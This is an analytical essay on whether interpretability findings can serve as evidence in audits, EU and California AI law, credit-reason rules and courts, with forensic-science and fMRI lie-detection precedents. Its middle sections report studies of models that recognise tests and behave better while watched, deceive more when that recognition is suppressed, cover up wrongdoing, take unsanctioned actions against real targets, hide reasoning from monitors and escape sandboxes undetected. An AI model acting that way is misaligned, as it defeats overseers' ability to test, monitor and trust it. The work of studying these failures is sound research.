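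The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising its international standard on audit evidence. It released a draft on August 5 (IAASB, 2026) and is accepting comments until December 15 (IAASB, *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, 2026). The draft strengthens the requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability, but the board deliberately chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, so the revision is unlikely to give AI auditors detailed help with neural networks. The board aims to finish the final text in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026).

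### A circuit diagram in the audit file

Suppose a developer tells an auditor that its model refuses to help write malware, and supplies a diagram, made by its own interpretability team, of 40 components that produce the refusal. ISA 500 covers a similar case, in which a company prepares its accounts using the work of a specialist in another field, called a management's expert. The auditor must evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, understand the work, and decide whether it supports the particular statement under audit.

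A developer's interpretability team can show its competence through its publications. Its objectivity is harder to establish, since the researchers may own shares in the developer and their managers may want to release the model soon. Auditors also consider whether an expert works under technical performance standards. Actuaries usually do, but researchers who use activation patching have no such standards.

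The auditor can make the diagram more reliable by redoing the work. She might first run the team's code on the team's prompts, which would expose a mistake in the arithmetic or a diagram of the wrong version of the model. In a more demanding check, which auditors call reperformance, she carries out the procedure independently, writing her own malware requests and choosing her own replacement prompts to see whether the same components turn up. This requires access to the model's internals. A few developers have begun to embed outside assessors, who might get that access. If the developer refuses to let her try, ISA 500 allows her to treat the refusal as evidence.

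She should also test the model's behaviour. If it refuses 99% of her requests in English, and that rate falls sharply when she disables the 40 components, the two findings support each other, and consistent evidence of different kinds is stronger than each item alone. If the model complies with a third of her requests in Portuguese, the evidence conflicts and she has to find out why. Even if everything agrees, the diagram cannot rule out a rewording that gets past these components, just as a company's books cannot rule out unrecorded debts.

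Auditors can sometimes trace a fault to its cause without interpretability. Farley and Lansang imagine an insurer whose AI system charges more in certain parts of town. The auditor confirms the pattern with test applications, then examines the insurer's systems and finds that the prices are based on old data, from a time when more young drivers lived there. Identifying a circuit in the model would have added little to that explanation.

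### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that score people's creditworthiness, sort job applicants or form part of many medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops such a system its provider, and the organisation that uses it, such as a bank or a hospital, its deployer. Five provisions could call for interpretability outputs. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the wording of two of these, Articles 13 and 14. Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) quotes the other three from the amended Act.

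| Provision | Duty | Output that might serve |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The provider makes the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and describes any features that help explain it | An attribution map with instructions |
| Article 14 | The provider enables human overseers to interpret the output correctly | The same map, or a probe that flags doubtful answers |
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | The provider documents the general logic of the system and its algorithms | A circuit |
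| Annex IV, point 2(e) | The provider assesses the technical measures that deployers need to interpret outputs | A study of how well the map works |
| Article 86 | The deployer explains the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to the person it affects | An attribution score for each data field |

The 2026 amendments kept these duties but postponed most of them, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies the high-risk duties from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities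 must comply by August 2, 2030. A company that starts selling an X-ray classifier to private clinics in July 2028 could therefore keep selling the same design without ever meeting these duties.

None of the five provisions clearly requires an interpretability output. Under Article 13, the provider describes the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such ability has nothing to describe. Article 14 may be stricter, because overseers must be able to interpret the output "correctly", taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. A regulator could argue that a heat map that misleads a radiologist prevents her from interpreting the output correctly, so adding the map moves the provider further from compliance. A provider could instead read the article as permission to use whatever tools exist. The regulator's reading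 seems better, because the same article requires providers to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system.

Mahale calls mechanistic interpretability the obvious source of evidence for the technical documentation. A circuit would be one account of a system's "general logic", but point 2(b) of Annex IV lists that logic among the design specifications, along with what the system optimises for and the relevance of its parameters. A provider could probably meet this requirement by describing the architecture, the training objective and the input data. This reading also fits the annex's coverage of all kinds of high-risk systems, including some simple enough for an engineer to read directly.

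The part of the Act containing Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026. But the article concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it before December 2027. In the meantime, people can rely on EU data protection law. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different personal data. A company can find this out by rerunning the model with altered data, without examining the model's internal workings.

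### No threshold for faithfulness

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. The Act has no equivalent requirement for explanations. The maker of an X-ray classifier must declare how accurate its diagnoses are, but the Act doesn't require it to measure how often its heat map highlights an area that the model ignored. The law also doesn't specify how to test whether an explanation is faithful to the model, how high a score must be, or whether a second analyst has to reach the same result. Mahale proposes a numerical test of whether analysts' results agree.

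There is a reasonable case for leaving the threshold out of the statute, because attribution methods and circuit discovery change faster than legislation. A law that named a method in 2024 might have committed companies to a poor one for years. The Act relies on European technical standards for such details, and if a provider follows them, its system is legally presumed to comply. But those standards are late, and the Act does not require them to include a measure of faithfulness.

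For most uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, including credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system before sale. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to the authorities on request. A complete set of documents could therefore contain a weak explanation for a long time before anyone qualified to question it reads it.

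### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It treats the most capable ones as posing systemic risk, and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, test them adversarially, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU did not postpone these duties, which have applied since August 2025. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

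"State of the art" could one day include internal inspection. If researchers showed that a probe reliably finds hidden objectives that behavioural tests miss, a provider would find it hard to justify leaving the probe out. For now, a provider can argue that an unvalidated method doesn't belong in a state-of-the-art evaluation.

The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Its safety chapter treats loss of control as a systemic risk and lists a model's lack of explainability as a possible source of systemic risks. It does not require providers to run probes or trace circuits. Its examples of evaluation methods are mostly behavioural, such as question sets, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, but they also include model organisms, another name for planted-behaviour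 models. Among emerging safety measures, the Code mentions transparency into a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. That text is an output and may not match the model's internal computation.

Providers who sign the Code must give the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, justifying their decision that its risks are acceptable. Interpretability findings could support that justification, especially for loss of control. The Code requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous, which includes being reproducible and valid outside the test setting. If an interpretability study counts as an evaluation, this requirement is the closest EU rules come to a quality standard for interpretability outputs, but it specifies no numbers. Signing the Code gives no legal presumption of compliance.

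For some AI systems built on general-purpose models, the amended Act lets the AI Office order a company to provide access to the system and explain it. The office may appoint outside experts to help. It could therefore ask for a circuit or probe reading that the company already had and have an expert examine it.

### Disclosure in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

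The law does not prescribe a method or a passing score, so developers can describe interpretability or whatever else they use. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. They may redact trade secrets from what they publish. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

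The duty to report critical safety incidents comes closer to requiring internal evidence. These incidents include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Someone has to decide whether the model deceived its developer or made a mistake. A validated deception probe would help, but the developer may decide from logs alone, and the law does not require it to use a probe to look for incidents.

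### Reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, US lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give the applicant specific reasons, including every principal one. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) identifies two purposes for the rule: to help applicants correct errors or improve their credit, and to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves.

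The task is simple for a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. Suppose a lender uses

score = 600 + 2 × (income in thousands of dollars) − 15 × (recent credit inquiries)

and refuses anyone below 680. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and four inquiries scores 620. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, and another is to compare her with those who only just passed.

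| Comparison group | Average income | Average inquiries | Points lost on income | Points lost on inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $70,000 | 3 | 60 | 15 |
| Applicants who just passed | $50,000 | 1 | 20 | 45 |

The main reason is income in the first comparison and inquiries in the second. Both answers are accurate, and they differ even though everyone can read the formula. With dozens of factors, a reason might appear in the notice under one method but not the other, since the commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

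A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so some lenders use attribution methods. A common one, Shapley values, starts from a reference applicant and switches the factors one at a time to the real applicant's values. It does this in every possible order and credits each factor with its average effect on the score. The lender still has to choose the reference applicant, and now also has to show that the factors with the largest Shapley values drove the decision.

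The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces Regulation B, has changed its view of explanation methods such as Shapley values. During the first Trump administration, it stressed the rule's flexibility. In 2022, under President Biden, it warned that a model's complexity is no excuse for failing to give proper reasons, and that explanations based on approximations of a model might not be accurate enough. The bureau can withdraw that warning because it was guidance, but lenders would still have to give specific reasons because the statute itself requires them.

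Credit law is therefore stricter than SB 53 in one respect. A lender that honestly gives a wrong reason may have broken the rule, while a California developer that honestly reports a doubtful internal finding has probably complied. But the lender's task is much easier. It has to explain one decision using a limited set of data fields, not prove that the model lacks a dangerous property. It can test each reason by changing a field and rerunning the model.

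### What a compliant filing proves

Suppose a developer writes that it searched its model's activations for a hidden objective and found none. Under SB 53, that statement may be enough for a published summary if it is true and doesn't mislead, even if the search would have missed half of all hidden objectives. A signatory to the EU's Code of Practice would have to include it in a wider justification and show that the work was rigorous, but no rule sets a maximum miss rate. An auditor applying ISA 500 would ask for the miss rate, and if she could not get enough evidence elsewhere, she would have to qualify her opinion or decline to give one. Doubt about the method is therefore a bigger problem for the developer in an audit than under a disclosure law.

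Seth and Sankarapu argue that governance texts presume evidence nobody can yet supply, but these laws are worded more modestly. With existing methods, providers can document a system's general logic and developers can summarise their risk assessments. A reader could still mistake these documents for proof of safety, when the law required only a description.

In *Governing Algorithmic Evidence*, Afroze proposes that US courts presume forensic AI evidence inadmissible if it lacks technical documentation like that required by the AI Act. This rule would be useful because an opponent has little to test without documentation. But it would be a mistake to presume that a documented system is reliable, because a provider can complete every part of the Act's Annex IV using a circuit analysis that nobody outside the company has tried to reproduce.

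## The case for requiring evidence from inside the model

Some researchers want stricter rules than these. They would require evidence from inside the model whenever a developer claims that it lacks a dangerous property, however well it behaved in testing. The idea goes back at least to 2020, when *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues) urged developers to make claims that outsiders could test against evidence, and recommended interpretability research to support audits. The argument has become more pressing since then because models have become better at recognising tests.

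### When a passed test changes nothing

An auditor starts with some estimate of the odds that a model has a hidden objective. Under Bayes' rule, she revises them after the model passes a test:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | hidden objective) / P(pass | no hidden objective)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose she puts the chance of a hidden objective at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that a model without one always passes, and that a model with one always passes too, because it recognises the test and behaves well until it is over. The ratio is then one, and her estimate stays at 5% even after a thousand tests of the same kind. If models without a hidden objective fail 2% of the time, the ratio is 1/0.98, or about 1.02, and a pass makes her very slightly more suspicious.

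A model that would sabotage its owner after release must have different weights from one that never would, because the same weights produce the same behaviour in the same circumstances. Inspecting the models' internals could therefore tell them apart even when no available test does. But the difference may be spread thinly over billions of weights, and today's analysts may not be able to find it.

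The ratio is exactly one only if the hiding model never gives itself away. Better tests make this less likely. Suppose the model slips in 2% of the tests that it mistakes for real use. It would then pass 100 independent tests with a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, and the auditor's estimate would fall from 5% to 0.7%. In practice the tests are not independent, because one team writes them all with the same tidy fake inboxes and implausible company names. Let *r* be the chance that a hiding model sees through the whole set, *s* its chance of slipping in each test if it doesn't, and *n* the number of tests. Then

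P(pass all | hidden objective) = *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)ⁿ

With *r* at 50%, the model passes all 100 tests 57% of the time. More tests of the same kind cannot bring that pass rate below 50% or the auditor's estimate below about 2.6%. She would do better to lower *r*, for example by building tests from records of real use.

The argument holds only if a model recognises tests and behaves better because of it. If a model recognises every test but behaves the same way everywhere, its test results are still good evidence.

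Failed tests are useful evidence in any case. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic, the model's developer, reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

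Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether this was because training had improved or because the models knew they were being evaluated. The models' outputs can fit both explanations equally well, but an experiment that suppresses a model's recognition of the test might distinguish between them.

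### What system cards report about recognition

Anthropic has tried experiments of this kind before releasing models. Developers usually publish a system card with a major model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included interpretability tests for the first time. The researchers compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training and used probes to look for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. They also inhibited the representations linked to that recognition to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

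*Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises a finding that the model became increasingly aware of evaluations during training. *Balancing rigor and utility* reports that when researchers subtracted the pattern for test recognition from the activations, the model's misalignment score rose from 0% to 8%. If that result holds up, the original 0% was partly due to the model recognising the test. An auditor should still ask for the control that subtracts a random pattern of the same size. The 8% is also a rate of bad behaviour in staged scenarios, not the probability that the model has a hidden objective.

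The white-box section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of activations during training, cases where the model covered up wrongdoing, and cases where it recognised a test without saying so. Inhibiting this recognition increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in other recent models. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access to an early version. The card ranks Mythos Preview as the company's best-aligned model by nearly every measure, but warns that the same methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems.

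*Claude knows when you're testing it* describes a study in which researchers used internal readouts to look for signs that the model thought it was being tested but didn't say so. They found such signs in 16–26% of safety-test transcripts but in fewer than 1% of transcripts of real use. The signal weakened when they rewrote the test prompts to sound like genuine users, so more realistic tests do seem to reduce recognition. Most test transcripts showed no sign of recognition, though the readouts may have missed some cases.

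The card for the later Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a stricter measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how far recognition of the test shaped what the model did. A score of 6 or more means that the readouts connect the recognition to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the change in behaviour. This omission is serious because the likelihood ratio depends on both. Recognition in 43% of transcripts could have made the model behave much better, or only made it more likely to mention that the scenario looked artificial.

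In all these examples, Anthropic's researchers use interpretability mainly to find out how far to trust the behavioural tests. Lawyers would call this impeachment, which means attacking a witness's credibility without having to prove what really happened. An immature method can do this more easily than it can prove absence, because a few confirmed cases of recognition are enough to cast doubt on the tests. But an auditor who discounts the tests still needs some other reason to believe the model is safe.

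Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely, and it supports this with four claims. The first three concern experience with earlier models, experience with training processes that researchers deliberately designed to go wrong, and the particular training that these models received. Only the fourth relies on the alignment assessment, which includes the tests. The first three lower the auditor's prior odds of such misalignment, so they still count even if the tests add nothing, but they also require her to trust the developer's account of how it trains its models. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

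### Models that are harder to monitor

Besides testing a model before release, a company can gather behavioural evidence by using monitors, often other language models, to review what an AI agent does and the reasoning it writes down while it works. This might reveal a hidden objective that testing missed. In December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening in the models AISI tests, some of them faster than the institute expected.

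One such property is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers ask them to, although they have difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

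In another experiment, the researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The newest model, whose developer AISI has not named, managed 32%.

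These results strengthen the case against relying on outputs alone. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) similarly observes that GPT-6 Astra performs better than its predecessors and is also better at avoiding monitoring. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that this is also a legal problem, because an AI system that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. But a decline in the reliability of evidence from outside a model doesn't make evidence from inside it more reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

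### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu use the argument to criticize existing law. They rank access to a model on five levels. A verifier at the lowest level can only query the model, and one at the second level can also see documents. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as activations, and white-box access adds the full weights and training data. State authorities with special legal powers have the highest level. The "audit gap" is the difference between the access that a rule's accepted evidence assumes and the access that independent verifiers can get.

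The paper calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support the conclusion. A fragile claim may still be true. Many internal findings in system cards are fragile for the first reason, because nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. Evidence from inside the model is therefore not enough on its own to meet the paper's criticism.

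They match claims to evidence as follows:

| Claim | Behavioural evidence | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within set bounds | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a certain capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The claim that behavioural tests are insufficient is well supported if the model can recognise the tests. But this doesn't show that interpretability evidence is needed, because other kinds of evidence might fill the gap. Anthropic's claims about its training history, for example, are neither behavioural tests nor interpretability outputs. A developer could also stop claiming that the model has no hidden objective and limit what the model can do, so that it would cause little harm even if it had one. Seth and Sankarapu reply that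 such controls address a different question, because they bound the risk only while they hold. That is true, but a regulator may care more about the harm than about the objective.

The paper applies its scale to 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and finds none for which verifiers have enough access to check every kind of claim. The paper acknowledges that these ratings are judgements. Only four of the 21 instruments were checked against the original legal texts, and the estimate of what access verifiers can get includes a view of what access they *should* be able to get.

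The paper gives California's SB 53 its worst rating, although it says the law accepts behavioural tests and documents, which verifiers can often obtain. That rating would make sense only if the law required developers to establish that a model has no hidden objective, but it requires less than that. The paper also wrongly says the law has no civil penalties. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit gets the best rating because most of what it covers, such as bias and robustness, can be tested from outside the model.

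### A modest demand

Seth and Sankarapu's remedy is surprisingly small given their sweeping diagnosis. Besides the limits on behavioural evidence in legal texts, they want the outside evaluators who already test models before release to voluntarily add three kinds of internal evidence. They do not ask legislators to make interpretability compulsory.

The paper's example is a developer's claim that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. The developer would first supply a probe that detects such requests in the model's activations and ranks a random positive example above a random negative one at least 95% of the time. It would then supply a patching result that identifies components whose removal makes refusals fall by at least 1.5 standard deviations. Finally, it would compare the model before and after safety training to show that the relevant pattern emerged during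 that training. The evaluator would set minimum scores in advance, rerun the analyses in a secure environment and publish the result even if it failed. The paper describes probes and smaller patching studies as feasible today for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but full patching on models above 405 billion as an aspiration.

This pilot would not test the claim that motivates the paper. It covers only claims that a model reliably does something in a given context. An evaluator can settle those with a set of test prompts, but no such test exists for a hidden objective. A successful pilot would usefully show that outsiders can reproduce internal findings, but not whether those findings can rule anything out.

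*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a stricter standard, with eight requirements that cover an audit from start to finish. Experts in the field where the model will be used define what counts as safe. Technical auditors then locate the circuits responsible and validate them. They explain their findings in terms the experts can use and estimate how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. If someone corrects a fault, the auditors check that the correction lasts and has no harmful side effects.

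According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight. They cannot find circuits automatically in large models, and they cannot translate a circuit faithfully into an expert's concepts with measured coverage. The second failure does more damage to claims that something is absent from a model. Suppose an auditor tells a hospital that a model's dosing advice depends on weight, age and kidney function. If that explanation covers 70% of the model's behaviour, a dangerous rule could be in the other 30%. Without a figure for coverage, the hospital doesn't know how much of the behaviour is unexplained.

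### Why a gap does not validate a method

Critics can accept everything above about behavioural tests and still reject the conclusion, because a lack of alternatives doesn't make an unproven method work. The likelihood ratio also applies to internal searches. Suppose a search misses 20% of hidden objectives and raises a false alarm on 10% of models without one. A clean result then has a ratio of 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, and lowers the auditor's estimate of the probability of a hidden objective from 5% to 1.2%. If the search instead misses 90%, the ratio is 0.9/0.9, and the estimate stays at 5%. If nobody has measured the miss rate, the auditor can't tell how much a clean result should change her estimate.

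Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap on its own, and they regard the danger of replacing one fragile assurance with another as the strongest objection to their proposal. To address it, they would require a probe, a patching result and a training comparison to agree. As with repeated searches in an audit, agreement adds little if all three depend on the same labelled examples, or if the developer has trained the model to produce the expected patterns, a risk that Seth and Sankarapu mention.

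There is some evidence that internal methods can find the properties investigators look for. Jordan Taylor gave a personal view on this in informal remarks about *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws partly on 25 expert interviews. Taylor said that investigators can usually find hidden goals that researchers have planted, for instance with white-box techniques, provided the model is aware of those goals. But Taylor warned that the task may become harder as models grow more capable and more aware of their situation. For properties that nobody planted, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question whether anyone can verify that a specific harmful mechanism is absent.

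The better answer to the critics is that a rule can demand internal evidence without assuming that good evidence exists. Seth and Sankarapu say that if their pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support. An auditor would follow the same principle if she refused to certify that a model has no hidden objective without a measured miss rate. Her refusal would do little harm if the developer could make a weaker claim instead. But if the law required the certificate for release, the same rule would keep every advanced model, including safe ones, off the market until researchers could measure the miss rate.

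## The case for waiting until the methods are validated

Some critics would give interpretability outputs no legal or regulatory weight until the methods have passed tests set in advance. An analyst who uses an untested method may well be right, but a judge can't know how often that method leads to wrong conclusions. The best evidence for this view comes from forensic science, where American courts admitted several methods before learning their error rates.

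### Hair, bite marks and fingerprints

For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs under a microscope and testified that a hair from a crime scene matched the defendant's. In 2002, FBI researchers used DNA to recheck some of these comparisons. Of the 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had found indistinguishable, 9 (11%) came from different people. That share would probably have been higher if the police had brought in more innocent suspects. In 2015, the first results of a much larger review showed that FBI examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the trials where prosecutors used hair comparisons against the defendant.

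Both findings appear in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). The report found bite-mark analysis even less reliable. In the few existing studies, the false-positive rate was typically above 10%, and examiners could not consistently agree on whether an injury was a human bite.

Many of these examiners believed in their own accuracy. They had long experience, but casework rarely reveals the right answer, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of 1 in 11 million, because the bureau had made 11 million identifications and knew of one mistake. When FBI researchers later tested examiners on prints whose source they knew, the results were compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 1 in 306. A developer that has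 used a deception probe for three years without a known failure has the same kind of evidence, since it won't learn of deceptions the probe missed unless something else exposes them.

In 2009 the National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* concluded that courts were admitting much forensic evidence without meaningful validation. Fingerprint examiners began measuring their errors in response. DNA analysts had faced similar pressure earlier. The first laboratories had no consistent rule for declaring a match, and in 1989 a New York court refused to admit their results. Scientists inside and outside forensics then developed reliable procedures, and DNA analysis became the standard for judging other forensic methods.

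Supporters of waiting infer that exclusion gives a field a reason to measure its errors and that early admission removes that reason. Two examples are weak support for a general rule. DNA analysts could also draw on decades of molecular biology, while interpretability has no comparable science behind it, so exclusion might not produce a reliable method nearly as quickly as it did for DNA analysis.

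### Foundational validity and validity as applied

In PCAST's terms, a method has foundational validity if empirical studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. Validity as applied means that a particular expert can use the method reliably and did so in the case at hand. PCAST matches the first to Rule 702's requirement of reliable methods and the second to its requirement of reliable application. An untested probe lacks foundational validity, even when a careful analyst uses it. A well-tested probe may lack validity as applied if the analyst uses it on a model that the developer has retrained since it was tested.

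Researchers establish a method's foundational validity differently depending on how much it relies on judgement. They can check a procedure step by step if it leaves almost nothing to the examiner, but if it involves a lot of judgement, they have to give many examiners problems with known answers and count the mistakes. Integrated Gradients with fixed settings is close to the first kind, although interpreting the highlighted pixels still takes judgement. Circuit analysis is the second kind because its results depend on the analyst's choices, so a validation study would have to test analysts as well as software.

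In a trial based on PCAST's criteria, a body with no stake in the result might train 200 models, plant hidden objectives in half of them, and give copies to several independent teams. Nobody who deals with the teams would know which models have hidden objectives. Each team would register its procedure beforehand, including the score that counts as a detection, and could not change it after seeing the results. The planted objectives would have to resemble those that auditors worry about, because a method that finds quirks taught in an afternoon might still miss an objective that developed over months of training.

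Even a perfect score would leave some doubt. If a team finds the hidden objective in all *n* of the models that have one, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 10 such models the limit is 26%, and with 100 it is 3%. PCAST gives the same figures for false positives and wants experts to tell juries the upper limit and leave inconclusive results out of the calculation. Otherwise, a method that gave 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests could be reported as having a 1% error rate, although every definite answer was wrong. An interpretability team could make its error rate look lower in the same way by declining to judge the difficult models.

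Forensic practitioners did not welcome the report. An abstract in AAFS (2018), from the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, applied PCAST's criteria to the report itself and objected that it had no peer review, an unacceptable error rate and no general acceptance. This is a weak argument because the report is a literature review, not forensic evidence like a bite-mark match that could help send someone to prison. According to the same abstract, practitioners are taking the recommendations seriously and running more studies of examiners' accuracy.

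The legal objection is more serious. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) reads the PCAST report as advising federal judges to refuse evidence from methods that lack foundational validity. But PCAST also leaves admissibility to the courts, and *PCAST on foundational validity* (2016), a post on a forensic science and law blog, questions whether it can do both. If Rule 702 requires foundational validity, judges aren't free to admit evidence without it. The best answer is probably that PCAST described a scientific standard, while judges apply a legal one in which a known error rate is only one factor. A strict rule of waiting for validation would therefore go beyond current law. It would also extend PCAST's reasoning from criminal trials to civil and regulatory decisions, where a higher error rate might be tolerable.

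### The brain scans of Lorne Semrau

The closest precedent for using a model's internals as evidence in court is a case about lie detection by brain scan. Prosecutors charged Lorne Semrau, who owned two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, with billing Medicare under codes that paid too much. He said he had acted in good faith. To support him, his lawyer turned to Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, which sold lie detection by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). This method tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. Laken agreed to test Semrau and testify for free.

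Judge Jane Stranch (2012) described Laken's experiments in *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, her opinion for the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Volunteers performed a task such as "stealing" a ring or a watch, then answered questions in the scanner. They were usually offered a modest payment if they lied without being detected. Laken reported accuracy of 86% to 97%, but conceded under cross-examination that a 2009 study with a mock act of sabotage had reached only 71%.

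Semrau had two scans of about 16 minutes each in December 2009. Laken concluded that Semrau was truthful about the billing codes but deceptive about a second set of charges, which concerned tests for involuntary movements. Semrau had complained of fatigue, so Laken rewrote the second set of questions, scanned him again in January and found him truthful.

Repeating a scan only after a bad result makes the test easier to pass. If a liar has a 20% chance of fooling each scan and the examiner allows up to three independent attempts, the liar's chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. An analyst creates the same problem by trying new layers and thresholds until a deception probe detects nothing.

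Laken also discounted the bad result by citing a study in which the scan had recognised only 6% of truthful people as truthful. In his report, he took this to mean that a "deceptive" result was only 6% accurate for someone who claimed to be telling the truth. Peter Imrey, a statistician, testified that this was wrong. If 100 truthful people and 100 liars were scanned and every liar was flagged, 94 of the truthful people would be flagged too, so 100 of the 194 people flagged, or 52%, would be lying. The bad result was therefore nearly worthless as evidence of guilt, but it didn't support innocence. *More on Semrau* (2012), a legal blog post, welcomed the court's recognition that it takes two numbers to describe a test's errors, but found the opinion unclear about what each error rate referred to.

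The trial court excluded the scans, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the decision on two grounds. On the first, Rule 702, it accepted that researchers had tested the method in the laboratory and published in peer-reviewed journals. But nobody knew the error rate for lies told outside the laboratory, and the court doubted that anyone could measure it, because only Semrau knew whether he was lying. His test also differed from the studies behind it. Semrau was 63, while the volunteers were between 18 and 50. None of the studies had asked people about conduct from years earlier with a prison sentence at stake, and none seemed to have used a third scan to settle a disagreement between the first two.

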